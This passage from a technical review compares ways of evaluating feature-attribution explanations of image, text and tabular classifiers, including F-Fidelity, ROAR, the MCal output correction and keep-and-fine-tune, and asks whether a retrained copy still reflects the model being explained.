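R-Fidelity's validation was similar, but it started from the pattern that determined the label in each dataset. Zheng and colleagues removed edges from this pattern, added irrelevant ones, and used the number of changed edges to set the true order of the explanations. R-Fidelity's correlation was −0.99 or better in seven of eight settings. In the eighth, R-Fidelity and the plain test both got the order exactly backwards, and they suspect the classifier was at fault.

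The method can be used on photographs, where no one has planted a pattern, because it starts from a computed explanation. But it assumes that this explanation is good enough for noise to make it worse, since adding noise to a random ranking would only produce another random ranking. Each step must also make the explanation noticeably worse. A map that covers a whole dog might lose little when noise swaps a few of its pixels for background.

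Noise can also change the shape of the deleted region. GradCAM's coarse maps select solid areas, which noise breaks up into scattered pixels. A test's score may reflect this change in shape as well as the explanation's loss of accuracy.

### Images, sensors and text

The table gives the correlation with the true order when the tester deletes important features. The correlation should be −1. PAM contains recordings of human activities from 17 body sensors, and Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. The experimenters did not run ROAR on text.

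| Dataset and network | Attribution method | Plain deletion | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | GradCAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | LayerCAM | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.26 | −0.26 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet | GradCAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| PAM, convolutional network | Integrated Gradients | 0.78 | −0.90 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
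| SST-2, transformer | Integrated Gradients | −0.94 | – | −1.00 | −1.00 |

In the first row, plain deletion and ROAR rank the explanations almost in reverse, so someone using either test would prefer noise to GradCAM. Only F-Fidelity gets the direction right, though its ranking still contains clear mistakes. For LayerCAM, a close relative of GradCAM, F-Fidelity's ranking is only weakly related to the true order. Zheng and colleagues call this superior performance, which is true only compared with the other tests.

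The change in shape may explain why plain deletion fails here. Scattered black pixels probably disrupt this ResNet more than one solid gap of the same size, so the noisier maps cause larger drops. When the tester deletes the unimportant features instead, noisier maps should cause larger drops, so the same bias favours the correct order. All four tests did recover the order perfectly on every image dataset when unimportant features were deleted. R-Fidelity and F-Fidelity sample randomly within the explanation, which scatters the deletions for both clean and noisy maps and should weaken the bias.

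ROAR's 0.99 needs a different explanation, because retraining makes both shapes familiar to the classifier. Zheng and colleagues attribute it to leakage through the mask and possible convergence problems. Leakage could reverse the order if the shape of a clean GradCAM map reveals the class and noise hides it.

On text, plain deletion did almost as well as the other tests, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs are a minor problem there. But their classifiers were small, and the SST-2 transformer wasn't especially robust. Its accuracy fell from 80.9% to 73.3% when a tenth of the tokens were masked, and fine-tuning raised the masked accuracy to 78.9%. The result is also compatible with Hase and colleagues' finding that masked training changed the ranking of attribution methods on SNLI, because recognising that an explanation is 40% noise is easier than choosing between two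 methods that both work.

### Fine-tuning or simply deleting less?

R-Fidelity and F-Fidelity have the same overall correlations, in both directions of deletion, in 12 of the 15 combinations of dataset, network and attribution method. The exceptions are GradCAM and LayerCAM on the CIFAR-100 ResNet, and a recurrent network on Boiler, a dataset for detecting mechanical faults. On Boiler, the two metrics differ when the tester deletes unimportant readings. The correlation should then be 1, but it is 0.53 for R-Fidelity and 0.86 for F-Fidelity.

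Most of the improvement over plain deletion therefore comes without any fine-tuning. But in all 12 ties both tests score a perfect 1 or −1, so the experiment can't show whether one is better. Steps of 5% noise instead of 20% would be harder to order and might reveal a difference between the tests.

Even the three exceptions don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues ran the older tests with their default settings, and R-Fidelity's default in the 2023 paper was to delete about 10% of the part under test. If they used that value, an explanation of 100 features would lose 10 under R-Fidelity and 50 under F-Fidelity. Larger deletions give a clearer signal if the network can handle them, so some of the gain may come from deleting more. Running F-Fidelity's deletions on the original network would separate the two effects, but Zheng and colleagues don't report that comparison.

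The paper reports an ablation with SmoothGrad-Squared on CIFAR-100, where fine-tuning markedly improved plain deletion and the full method did best. But R-Fidelity already ranked the explanations perfectly in that setting, so fine-tuning wasn't necessary. The same ablation with GradCAM would have been more informative.

Zheng and colleagues recommend masking 5 or 10% of the input at random before choosing a test. They advise using F-Fidelity if accuracy falls sharply, and say plain deletion should be enough if it barely changes. This check takes little compute and is a sensible way to spot problems with plain deletion, but it doesn't predict when fine-tuning will help more than partial deletion. The CIFAR-100 ResNet lost 31 points of accuracy with 10% of its pixels masked, yet R-Fidelity still ordered the SmoothGrad-Squared maps perfectly on it.

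### Finding the size of the important region

An attribution method gives every feature a score but doesn't say where the important ones end. Zheng and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, F-Fidelity can find this boundary. They assume that:

- The features fall into tiers of importance, and each tier has the same size in every input.
- The chance of a correct prediction depends only on how many features of each tier are visible, and one more visible feature from a higher tier outweighs any number from lower tiers.
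- The explanation ranks features by their exact Shapley values.
- The fine-tuned copy responds ideally to inputs with up to a fraction β of the features masked.

Let c₁ be the size of the top tier and e(s) the expected fall in accuracy when the tester deletes from the s highest-ranked features. By the theorem, e(s) rises or stays level until s reaches c₁, and it declines once s exceeds both c₁ and βn/α.

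The reason is dilution. After the cap takes effect, the tester deletes a fixed number of features, and enlarging the explanation beyond the top tier spreads these deletions over less important features. With 1,000 features and the default settings, the expected number of deletions from the top tier is as follows:

| Explanation size s | 50 | 100 | 200 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
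| Top tier of 250 features | 25 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Top tier of 100 features | 25 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 10 |

In the first row, the decline starts at 250, the size of the top tier. In the second row, it starts at 200, which is βn/α rather than the size of the tier. The tester would need a smaller β to find the boundary at 100, so they have to compare curves for several values of β.

In an experiment on coloured images of handwritten digits, where the digit filled 10, 15, 20 or 25% of the image, the curves levelled off and turned roughly where the theorem predicted, though the bends were smooth instead of sharp. Photographs fit the theorem's assumptions much less well, because objects vary in size and losing one pixel of a dog's face is unlikely to matter more than losing the rest of the scene.

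### The network explained and the network queried

In the published algorithm, the explanation describes the original network, but every prediction used in the score, including the one for the whole input, comes from the fine-tuned copy. The project page, TrustAI4S Lab's *Finetune Fidelity (F-Fidelity)*, calls this copy a "proxy model".

F-Fidelity tests a standard network's explanations on a copy trained with masked inputs, a combination for which Brocki and Chung report no results. This keeps the explanations fixed, but an explanation can score badly because the copy relies on different features from the original network. The score also depends on whether the copy predicts the correct label, regardless of the original network's prediction. If the original network classifies an image of a cat as a dog, the copy is still scored on whether it classifies the image as a cat.

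The copies aren't always close to the originals. On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning hardly changed the ResNet's accuracy on whole images, but it lowered a vision transformer's accuracy from 50.3 to 46.9%. On Boiler, it raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 82.2 to 86.4%. The ResNet was fine-tuned for 100 passes through the data, as many as in its original training. Zheng and colleagues report that the two ResNets' predictions on whole images largely agree, and they show a few similar GradCAM maps, but this comparison is as coarse as the one Hesse and colleagues made.

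As β increased, the copy handled missing pixels better, but its predictions agreed less with the original network's. Copies trained with large values stayed above 60% accuracy with half the pixels masked. Zheng and colleagues chose 0.1 as a compromise. Varying β from 0.05 to 0.25 made little difference to how well the test ordered explanations, but they only tested this on 400 of the coloured digits. They don't report how β affects the −0.60 for GradCAM on CIFAR-100, where there was more room for improvement.

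### Choosing between methods

Most users of a deletion test want to choose between attribution methods, but the noise experiment does not compare them. A test could be biased towards all gradient methods over all coarse maps and still order the noisy versions within each group correctly. The experiment also does not address the largest reordering that Brocki and Chung found, between signed and unsigned scores, because F-Fidelity defines explanations as having only non-negative scores.

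Zheng and colleagues compared GradCAM with plain gradients. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy fell by an average of 22.9 points when they deleted from GradCAM's explanations and 20.2 points when they deleted from those of plain gradients. Deleting from the rest of the image lowered accuracy by 5.5 and 10.5 points respectively, so GradCAM did better on both scores. It also did better on ImageNet, but there they fine-tuned and tested on the same images, and deletions may hardly affect a fine-tuned copy that has memorised the labels. The true order is not known in either case, although ranking GradCAM higher agrees with how the maps look.

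F-Fidelity is faster than ROAR when there are several explanation methods to compare. Testing the two explanation methods on Tiny ImageNet took 67 minutes with F-Fidelity and 123 with ROAR. Each additional one would add about nine minutes with F-Fidelity and roughly an hour with ROAR.

No independent replication or detailed critique of F-Fidelity seems to have appeared by late 2026. Later papers differ on which network a test should query. Cai and colleagues propose fine-tuning only the last layer, on images that keep just the highest-ranked features, so that most of the original network stays fixed. Because the explanations determine these training masks, the masks can again reveal the class. Zhu and colleagues fill the gaps with a diffusion model and want to assess the original network rather than a fine-tuned one. F-Fidelity fails the validity condition as Madsen and colleagues define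 it in the Steerling-8B paper, because the model being explained has never trained on masked inputs.

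## Correcting only the output of a frozen model

F-Fidelity fine-tunes a copy of the network, while two later proposals change much less of the model. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave all the parameters unchanged and correct only the output. Cai and colleagues retrain only the last layer. Both methods take far less computation than full retraining, but they can work only if the frozen part still passes on the information in the visible features.

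### A shift in the predicted classes

In an example from Sridhar and colleagues, a vision transformer correctly classified a brain scan as showing a tumour. When they masked areas away from the tumour, the prediction changed to "healthy". The model made this mistake on many scans, and masking systematically pushed its predictions towards "healthy". They call such a shift missingness bias and measure it by

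missingness bias = Σ q′(c) × log [q′(c) / q(c)], summed over the classes c

Here q(c) is the share of whole inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q′(c) is the share after random masking. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of shares are equal. If a model predicts a tumour for 60% of whole scans but only 30% of masked ones, the bias is 0.3 × log(0.3/0.6) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.4) = 0.18.

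Sridhar and colleagues credit the measure to Jain and colleagues, who used a slightly different one, the entropy of the predicted classes, −Σ q′(c) log q′(c). This entropy falls when predictions concentrate on a few classes. If the model assigns whole inputs evenly to C classes, the divergence is log C minus this entropy. After Jain and colleagues blacked out a random half of each ImageNet photograph, ResNet-50's predictions concentrated on a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton".

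### Fitting the correction

Sridhar and colleagues' method, MCal, adds a small linear correction after the frozen model:

1. Run the model on a whole input and record the class it predicts.
2. Mask some features at random, run the model again and record its logits z.
3. Fit a matrix W and a vector b so that the corrected logits Wz + b predict the class from step 1, using cross-entropy loss.
4. Apply this correction whenever an explanation method or a deletion test runs the model on a masked input.

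Like Frye and colleagues' copy, MCal learns from the original model's outputs rather than the true labels, but it uses only the predicted class, not the probabilities.

For one masked input whose recorded class is c, the loss is

−(Wz + b)_c + log Σ exp((Wz + b)_j), summed over the classes j

The first term is linear in W and b and the second is convex, so the loss is convex. Training therefore can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, and the starting values hardly matter, although the frozen model's response to masks still depends on its own random seed. With four classes, the correction has only 20 parameters, and fitting took at most five seconds in the experiments that timed it. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it would have about a million, and Sridhar and colleagues recommend a penalty on the parameters or a diagonal W to avoid overfitting.

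They also recommend a separate correction for each masking rate. Suppose masking raises the logit for "healthy" by 1 when 10% of a scan is hidden and by 6 when 90% is hidden. A single correction of 3 would subtract too much in the first case and too little in the second. But with separate corrections, a deletion curve uses a different function at each step, so part of a drop may come from the change of function. This doesn't affect comparisons between explanations of the same size.

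### Comparison with retraining

The experiments used medical data. A vision transformer handled images masked with black patches, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct handled exam questions masked with a placeholder word, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, handled tables masked with average values. The retrained models were fine-tuned with each feature masked half the time. The table gives the missingness bias averaged over masking rates from zero to about 90%.

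| Dataset | Frozen model | Retrained model | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.0007 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.0267 | 0.0088 |
| Breast tissue images | 0.187 | 0.0219 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA (exam questions) | 0.161 | 0.170 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA (exam questions) | 0.189 | 0.152 | 0.0090 |
| PhysioNet (table) | 0.117 | 0.0056 | 0.0050 |
| Breast cancer (table) | 0.102 | 0.0057 | 0.00002 |
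| Fetal heart monitoring (table) | 0.106 | 0.0066 | 0.0034 |

MCal has lower bias than retraining on seven of the eight datasets, but the comparison favours MCal because it used a separate correction for each masking rate, while a single retrained model had to handle them all. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that MCal typically does worse than retraining when it uses one correction for all rates. Retraining hardly helped Llama, but masked fine-tuning worked well for BERT and RoBERTa, so this particular fine-tuning may have been ineffective. For Llama, Sridhar and colleagues report the bias and the accuracy on masked MedQA questions, but no deletion test.

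Sridhar and colleagues tested explanations on the brain scans, where LIME and SHAP (a family of Shapley methods) had better sufficiency after the correction. Comprehensiveness also fell, which is usually taken to mean worse explanations, but they interpret it as a sign of a more robust model. Both changes could have the same cause. MCal trains the output to keep the original prediction when features are missing, so confidence may fall less whichever features the tester removes. Scoring random explanations before and after the correction would show how much of the improvement in sufficiency comes from this effect.

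Jain and colleagues' experiment with four sets of LIME scores would be a better test. After they retrained ResNet-50 with half the patches removed, deleting patches according to its own scores changed its predictions faster than deleting them according to any of the other three sets. Sridhar and colleagues don't report this test for MCal.

MCal can also correct the output of a commercial model if the provider gives access to the logits. Sridhar and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini on selected exam questions. In one question about a drug's side effects, LIME gave more weight to "hematuria" (blood in the urine) after the correction. They note that medical experts still need to check such examples.

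*Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) describes a related method, ReCalX, which corrects the model's confidence on masked inputs rather than the shift between classes.

### How superficial is the bias?

Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial artifact of the output. Their results support this for the share of inputs assigned to each class, but a model can match those shares and still misclassify individual inputs. Suppose that 60% of scans show a tumour and the tester masks every scan completely. An ideal mask-trained model always predicts a tumour. It is right 60% of the time, and its missingness bias is log(1/0.6) = 0.51. A model that predicts a tumour for a random 60% of scans has no missingness bias, but it is right only 52% of the time. Some of the bias left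 after retraining may therefore be a correct response to missing information.

Accuracy on masked inputs is more informative. Sridhar and colleagues write that MCal improved this accuracy at every masking rate, although in a figure caption they describe it as comparable to the frozen model's. They don't compare it with the retrained models' accuracy.

There is also a limit to what any output correction can do. In this invented example, each pair gives the logits for "tumour" and "healthy":

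| | Whole scan | Masked, case A | Masked, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient with a tumour | (3, 1) | (3, 5) | (2, 5) |
| Healthy patient | (1, 3) | (1, 7) | (2, 5) |

In case A, masking has added 4 to the second logit, and subtracting 4 restores both predictions. In case B, the two patients have the same logits, so no correction to the logits can give them different predictions, even if the tumour is still visible in the masked scan.

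Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, show that masks disturb a network well before its output. The border of a blacked-out region is a sharp edge that strongly activates the edge-detecting filters in early layers. Their method, layer masking, leaves ResNet-50's weights unchanged but removes the masked region again at every layer, filling a narrow strip along its border with averages of the neighbouring values. The table gives ImageNet accuracy averaged over all masking rates, with square patches removed in three orders. Saliency comes from existing maps of the regions important for each class.

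| Patches removed | Black patches | Grey patches | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 18% | 24% | 58% |
| Most salient first | 34% | 37% | 48% |
| Least salient first | 58% | 62% | 70% |

With black or grey patches, random deletion does more damage than deleting the most salient patches, so a deletion test would rank random scores above the saliency maps. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute this to scattered patches looking like a maze or crossword. With layer masking, deleting the most salient patches does more damage than random deletion, as expected. The same weights can therefore make much better use of the visible patches if the masks don't disturb the inner layers.

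This doesn't show how much MCal could recover from ResNet-50's logits. But Sridhar and colleagues tested no convolutional networks, and they accept that the bias may be harder to correct in other kinds of model. Jain and colleagues found much less bias in vision transformers, even with blacked-out patches.

Balasubramanian and Feizi also found a problem that random masking in training doesn't fully solve. They covered whole objects with grey, then cut the same masks into four pieces and rearranged them. From the differences in accuracy, they concluded that even a ResNet-50 pretrained with grey masks relied partly on the outline of the mask for some classes, such as sunglasses. A network doesn't learn to associate outlines with classes from random masks, but it can still learn what sunglasses look like from ordinary photographs. MCal can't remove this effect either, because its only input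 is the logits, not the shape of the mask.

### The sign problem in ROAR

Cai and colleagues started from a different problem, the poor performance of well-known gradient methods under ROAR. They blame features with negative attribution scores. ROAR leaves these features in the image, where they can become more informative.

Cai and colleagues show a handwritten 7 in which the pixels with negative scores form a 1. Suppose that every 1 and every 7 has the same vertical stroke, so the stroke alone doesn't distinguish them. In a 1, the stroke is the main evidence for the class, so ROAR deletes it. In a 7, it counts as evidence for a 1, so it gets a negative score and stays. After the deletion, only the 7s have the stroke, and the retrained classifier can use it to recognise them. Cai and colleagues prove that the stroke becomes more informative about the class, assuming that ROAR deletes it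 from every 1. As in leakage through the mask, the deletion depends on the class, but here the remaining pixels reveal the class.

A negative score doesn't require the feature to lower the logit of the right class. Let ξ(c) be the amount that a feature adds to the logit of class c. The feature lowers the probability of the right class y if

exp(ξ(y)) < the average of exp(ξ(c)) over the other classes, weighted by their probabilities without the feature

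Suppose "cat" and "dog" are the only classes and have equal logits. A feature that adds 1 to the "cat" logit and 2 to the "dog" logit lowers the probability of "cat" from 50% to 27%.

On MNIST, a network retrained without the 90% of pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest still reached 97.0% accuracy, compared with 78.6% when the same share of pixels was deleted at random. Integrated Gradients therefore scores much worse than random under ROAR.

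### Keeping the top features

The simplest remedy is to delete features by the absolute value of their scores. But redundant features often have low scores, so they would remain and still help the retrained classifier. Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top-ranked features and delete the rest, so that higher accuracy means a better explanation. Hooker and colleagues had tried this and found that it distinguished poorly between attribution methods. Cai and colleagues argue that ROAR seemed to distinguish them better only because the comparison mixed signed methods with unsigned ones, which avoid the sign problem.

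Keep-and-fine-tune reduces the amount of retraining by starting from the original network and using 20% of the training images. Its head-only variant uses 10% and updates only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into logits. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 90% of the pixels deleted. On whole images, the network reached 94.4%.

| What the tester does | Random | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
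|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the top pixels and retrains (ROAR) | 63.3% | 74.1% | 84.2% | 79.5% |
| Keeps the top pixels and retrains | 63.3% | 72.6% | 83.5% | 83.9% |
| Keeps the top pixels and fine-tunes all layers | 42.2% | 46.4% | 62.5% | 70.0% |
| Keeps the top pixels and fine-tunes the last layer | 19.1% | 19.8% | 23.9% | 31.6% |

The last three rows rank the methods in the same order, so the much shorter training didn't change the ranking here. The hundredfold speed-up comes from using a tenth of the images for a tenth of the passes. In the small experiments, the last layer also trained on a tenth of the images, for 10 passes. Full training took 30 passes on MNIST, 80 on CIFAR-10 and 300 on STL10, so it processed 30, 80 and 300 times as many images.

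The masks in all these tests depend on the explanation rather than being random, so they can leak the class. Leakage makes an attribution method look worse under ROAR, which removes the top features, but better when the tester keeps them. L2X's one-pixel code could therefore score well under keep-and-retrain. Freezing most layers probably makes such a code harder to learn, but Cai and colleagues don't test for it.

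The researchers expected from theory that Integrated Gradients would come first, and they treat that result as a sign that their test is valid. This is weak evidence, because a test should be able to show that the theory is wrong. On ImageNet, the expectation held only in part. With 10% of the pixels kept and only the last layer updated, Integrated Gradients reached 24.7% on ResNet-50, against 13.0% for random pixels. On Swin, a type of vision transformer, it reached 9.9% against 8.0%. A version of Integrated Gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image reached 42.9% on Swin, so the test could detect a better explanation for that model.

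Cai and colleagues suggest that contributions may cancel along the path that Integrated Gradients follows. For the function (x₁ − x₂)², the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) keeps both features equal, so the gradient is always zero and both features receive zero attribution. Yet setting only one feature to zero changes the output from 0 to 1.

### What the frozen layers lose

The results for random pixels are also evidence about whether missingness bias is superficial. If h is the input to the last layer and Vh + a is the vector of logits, MCal computes W(Vh + a) + b. This is again a linear function of h, so a new last layer can represent any correction that MCal can make, and many others.

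In Cai and colleagues' tests with 10% of the pixels visible, a network with a new last layer reached 19% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 63% after full retraining. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 reached 13% with a new last layer, while Hooker and colleagues reached 63.5% by training the same architecture from scratch at the same masking rate. Cai and colleagues used less data to train the last layer, so these gaps overstate the damage in the frozen layers. But the gaps are large enough to suggest that these networks lose much of the usable information before the output. Correcting the output may still give each class its usual share of the predictions.

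The two proposals leave different parts of the model unchanged:

| | MCal | Head-only fine-tuning | Counterfactual Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original parameters changed | none | last layer | all layers |
| Masks used for fitting | random | follow the explanation | random |
| Training target | the model's own predictions | true labels | true labels |
| Separate fits needed | one per masking rate | one per attribution method and masking rate | one |

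With MCal, all attribution methods share the same corrected model at a given masking rate. Head-only fine-tuning keeps the internal features but gives them new weights for each attribution method, so each method is tested on a slightly different classifier. MCal can change predictions on whole inputs if developers apply the same correction to every input. For example, a correction that counteracts a shift towards "healthy" on masked scans could turn a borderline whole scan from "healthy" to "tumour". Applying the correction only to masked inputs avoids this.

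## Whether the retrained model is still the one being explained

Training on masked inputs usually changes a network's parameters, and the retrained network may reach the same predictions in a different way. How much this matters depends on which network people use, which one the attribution method explains, and which one the deletion test queries.

| Procedure | Network in use | Network explained | Network queried |
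|---|---|---|---|
| Masked fine-tuning, with the result deployed | mask-trained | mask-trained | mask-trained |
| Single-deletion score, used to judge an existing network | standard | fine-tuned copy | fine-tuned copy |
| F-Fidelity | standard | standard | fine-tuned copy |
| EVAL-X, used on another model's explanations | standard | standard | separate evaluator |

### Deployed models, copies and evaluators

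If developers deploy the mask-trained model, it is also the model being explained. Madsen and colleagues require a faithfulness test to apply to a specific model, and even to a single prediction, which rules out tests that retrain the model or query a proxy. They also argue that the extra training should do little harm, because language models have many more parameters than a classification task needs and can therefore learn to handle masks as well.

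Only people who can choose the model can use this solution, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge. Deletion scores can also still fail to show which features the model relies on. Suppose every horse photograph carries the same watermark twice, on the left and on the right. One mask-trained network uses the left watermark and falls back on the right one when the left is hidden, and another does the reverse. The two networks can agree on every whole photograph and every masked one, and deleting either watermark alone changes neither network's prediction. But if someone pastes a different watermark over the left one, only the first network changes its prediction.

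A fine-tuned copy is more practical when the original has to stay in use. The copy starts from the original's parameters and usually keeps its accuracy, so fine-tuning may have changed little except the response to masked regions. Hesse and colleagues accept that their fine-tuning could alter a network's behaviour, but say it hardly affected accuracy or the learned features, so the fine-tuned networks are about as suitable for later use as the originals. This is a good argument for deploying the fine-tuned network but a weaker one for treating its scores as the original's, because their similarity checks used only unmasked photographs.

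Because a separate evaluator is independent of the explainer, the two can't develop a shared code, and the same network scores every explanation. A radiologist could reasonably use it to check whether the highlighted regions of an X-ray contain enough evidence for a diagnosis. Hase and colleagues object that its scores may not reflect whether an explanation is faithful to the model that performs the task. Any informative feature can raise an explanation's score, even one that the model doesn't use.

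### Agreement on whole inputs

Suppose that an original model f and its copy g give the same output on every whole input x. The tester removes some features, which leaves x_S. The difference between the two deletion scores is

[f(x) − f(x_S)] − [g(x) − g(x_S)] = g(x_S) − f(x_S)

Agreement between the original and retrained models on whole inputs does not limit how far their scores can differ, because the outputs on the whole input cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. The earlier example with features x₁ and x₂ is one such case.

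Some of the difference is intended, since masked fine-tuning is meant to change the response to x_S. But it may also unintentionally change how the network gets from a whole input to its prediction. A deletion test on the copy can't distinguish these two changes, because both show up only as a different output on x_S.

Equal accuracy is even weaker evidence than equal outputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed. Their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, yet pairs of them disagreed on an average of 16% of the test photographs. On heavily pixelated photographs, the standard deviation of their accuracy rose to 2.4 points. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if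 it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently on other inputs.

They also found that equally accurate models can differ in how much they rely on gender stereotypes. They pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times on two tasks. For each classifier, they measured how strongly it associated each profession with women or men, then correlated these associations with the actual share of women in each profession. A higher correlation suggests that the classifier relies more on stereotypes.

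| Task | Test score | Correlation with real employment shares |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether sentences are similar | 0.87 to 0.90 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 0.960 to 0.965 | 0.26 to 0.51 |

The classifiers' test scores were only weakly related to their use of gender, with a rank correlation of 0.21 on the first task and 0.08 on the second.

This shows that classifiers with similar accuracy can differ greatly in which features they rely on, but not that masked fine-tuning causes such differences. A copy fine-tuned from a trained classifier is probably more similar to it than two separately trained classifiers are to each other. Differences between seeds would still be a useful baseline. If a copy differs from its original as much as a classifier trained from another seed does, starting from the same parameters has preserved little.

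### Does masking change what a network relies on?

Some kinds of masking were invented to have this effect. Cutout blanks a random rectangle in each training image, and CutMix fills the rectangle with part of another image and mixes the labels. According to *CutMix* (2019), both are meant to make the network use the full extent of an object as evidence for its class. If this works, the network relies on features it would otherwise have neglected.

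*Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* (Oh and Yun, 2024) proves, in a simplified setting, that masking parts of training images can change which features a network learns. Each artificial image is made of patches, one containing a feature that indicates the class, another containing strong noise, and the rest containing weaker noise. Some features are common, like a cat's face, and others are rarer, like its tail. With ordinary training, a two-layer network learns the common features but fits the images with rarer ones by memorising their noise. Cutout sometimes removes the strong noise patch, so memorising it helps less and the network learns some of the rarer features too. With CutMix, the network learns even the rarest features.

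Two networks can therefore classify the same training image correctly, one using the cat's tail and the other using background noise. In this setting, though, changing what the network relies on improves accuracy on new images, so a developer could notice the change. The proof also assumes training starts from random parameters, while most of the copies in the deletion experiments start from a trained network.

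Direct measurements on real images are scarcer. *FMix* (2020) used GradCAM maps to compare how much early features contribute to a classifier's output. The score was 146 for ordinary training, 162 for MixUp, which blends two whole images, and 131 for CutMix. The two augmentations changed the attributions in opposite directions, but neither blanks out pixels as a deletion test does.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) measured shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but aren't part of what the label describes. Its bird photographs had two shortcuts, the background and a watermark, and networks fine-tuned in the ordinary way relied on both. Adding versions with swapped backgrounds to the training images lowered accuracy on the watermark group of photographs from 97.3% to 93.5%. Training with the watermark switched on and off lowered accuracy on the background group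 from 91.9% to 86.2%. Both drops are consistent with the networks relying more on one shortcut when training discouraged the other.

Random masks could have a similar side effect. A small grey patch can hide an entire watermark but only part of the background, so training with such patches might make the classifier rely more on the background. This is a guess from a related experiment, which swapped backgrounds instead of deleting them.

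Retraining can also be used deliberately to change which features an existing classifier relies on. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, look for shortcuts in a trained classifier's internal features and then retrain it to ignore them. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) alters the image regions that decide a classifier's prediction and uses the altered images as training examples, also to reduce its use of shortcuts. Both methods target particular features, unlike random masks. No published study seems to have measured a classifier's reliance on a known feature before and after fine-tuning with random masks.

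### Copying outputs or freezing layers

Frye and colleagues trained the copy on the original's outputs instead of the true labels, which is one way to keep it close to the original. But two originals that agree on every whole input have the same ideal copy, so the argument from agreement on whole inputs still applies in full.

Freezing most of the network is a more substantial reply, because it preserves part of the original model's computation. Cai and colleagues argue that retraining only the last layer keeps the evaluation focused on the original model's behaviour. The frozen layers do limit the retrained copy, since its new last layer can't use a feature that they don't pass on.

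Retraining only the last layer can still change which of the available features the model uses. Suppose the frozen layers produce one number for the watermark and another for the horse, and the two are equal in every training photograph. The original last layer gives them weights of 1 and 0. A new last layer with weights of 0 and 1 makes the same predictions on these photographs but uses the horse instead of the watermark. *Mark My Words* (2023) reports a comparable effect in networks pretrained on ImageNet. Leaving out the internal features most sensitive to watermarks suppressed the fine-tuned networks' reliance on watermarks without a significant loss of performance.

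Freezing other layers instead wouldn't give a general guarantee. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) separated shortcut learning in image classifiers into the encoding of the shortcut and the loss of the features that should determine the class. Both involved multiple layers, with earlier layers generally contributing more to the encoding and later layers more to the loss of those features. The paper concludes that the choice of layers to freeze should depend on the dataset and the architecture.

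MCal avoids the problem by keeping all the original parameters, but it can't recover information that the network has lost before its output.

### The case for testing the original model

The opposing view is that a standard model's odd response to masked inputs is a fact about that model. Hase and colleagues accept this point but prefer mask-trained models.

Such facts can matter in practice. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks with different seeds to detect an eye disease in photographs of the retina, then compared two of them more closely. The two networks' confidence was about equally reliable on photographs from the four types of camera in the training data, but its reliability differed clearly on photographs from a fifth type. A clinic that buys the fifth type needs to know how its own network responds to those photographs, and an engineer whose classifier will receive damaged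 text needs to know how that particular classifier responds to the damage.

An outside auditor often can't retrain the model. A regulator with only query access to a bank's credit model, for example, can't fine-tune it, and if the regulator tested a substitute, the bank could easily object that the findings don't apply to its own model. The regulator can still delete features from the original model's inputs and report the result as the model's sensitivity to that kind of deletion, but it would be a mistake to present it as the importance of the deleted information.

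### At least one more model

Statisticians had the same dispute about tables of data. A common way to measure a feature's importance is to shuffle its values between rows, run the fitted model again and record how much its error increases. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Giles Hooker (not the Hooker of ROAR) and Mentch (2019) object that shuffling creates combinations that never occur, such as pregnant men, so the model has to extrapolate far from its training data. They later added Zhou as a co-author and a subtitle that sums up their argument, "Variable Importance Requires at least One More Model".

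In their main simulation, the outcome is a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features each have a weight of 1. When the features were independent, shuffling ranked them correctly. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, shuffling with random forests and neural networks ranked these two above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2.

A simpler simulation shows why. The outcome depends only on x₁, but x₂ is closely correlated with it, so almost no training points have a high x₁ and a low x₂. The predictions of 100 small neural networks fitted to such data varied much more in these sparse regions than near the data. Shuffling x₂ moves many points into the sparse regions, and the unstable predictions there make an irrelevant feature look important.

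Hooker and Mentch compare four alternatives:

- Replace the feature with values that are realistic given the other features, and keep the fitted model.
- Remove the feature and fit a new model.
- Shuffle the feature and fit a new model to the shuffled data.
- Replace the feature with realistic values and fit a new model to the result.

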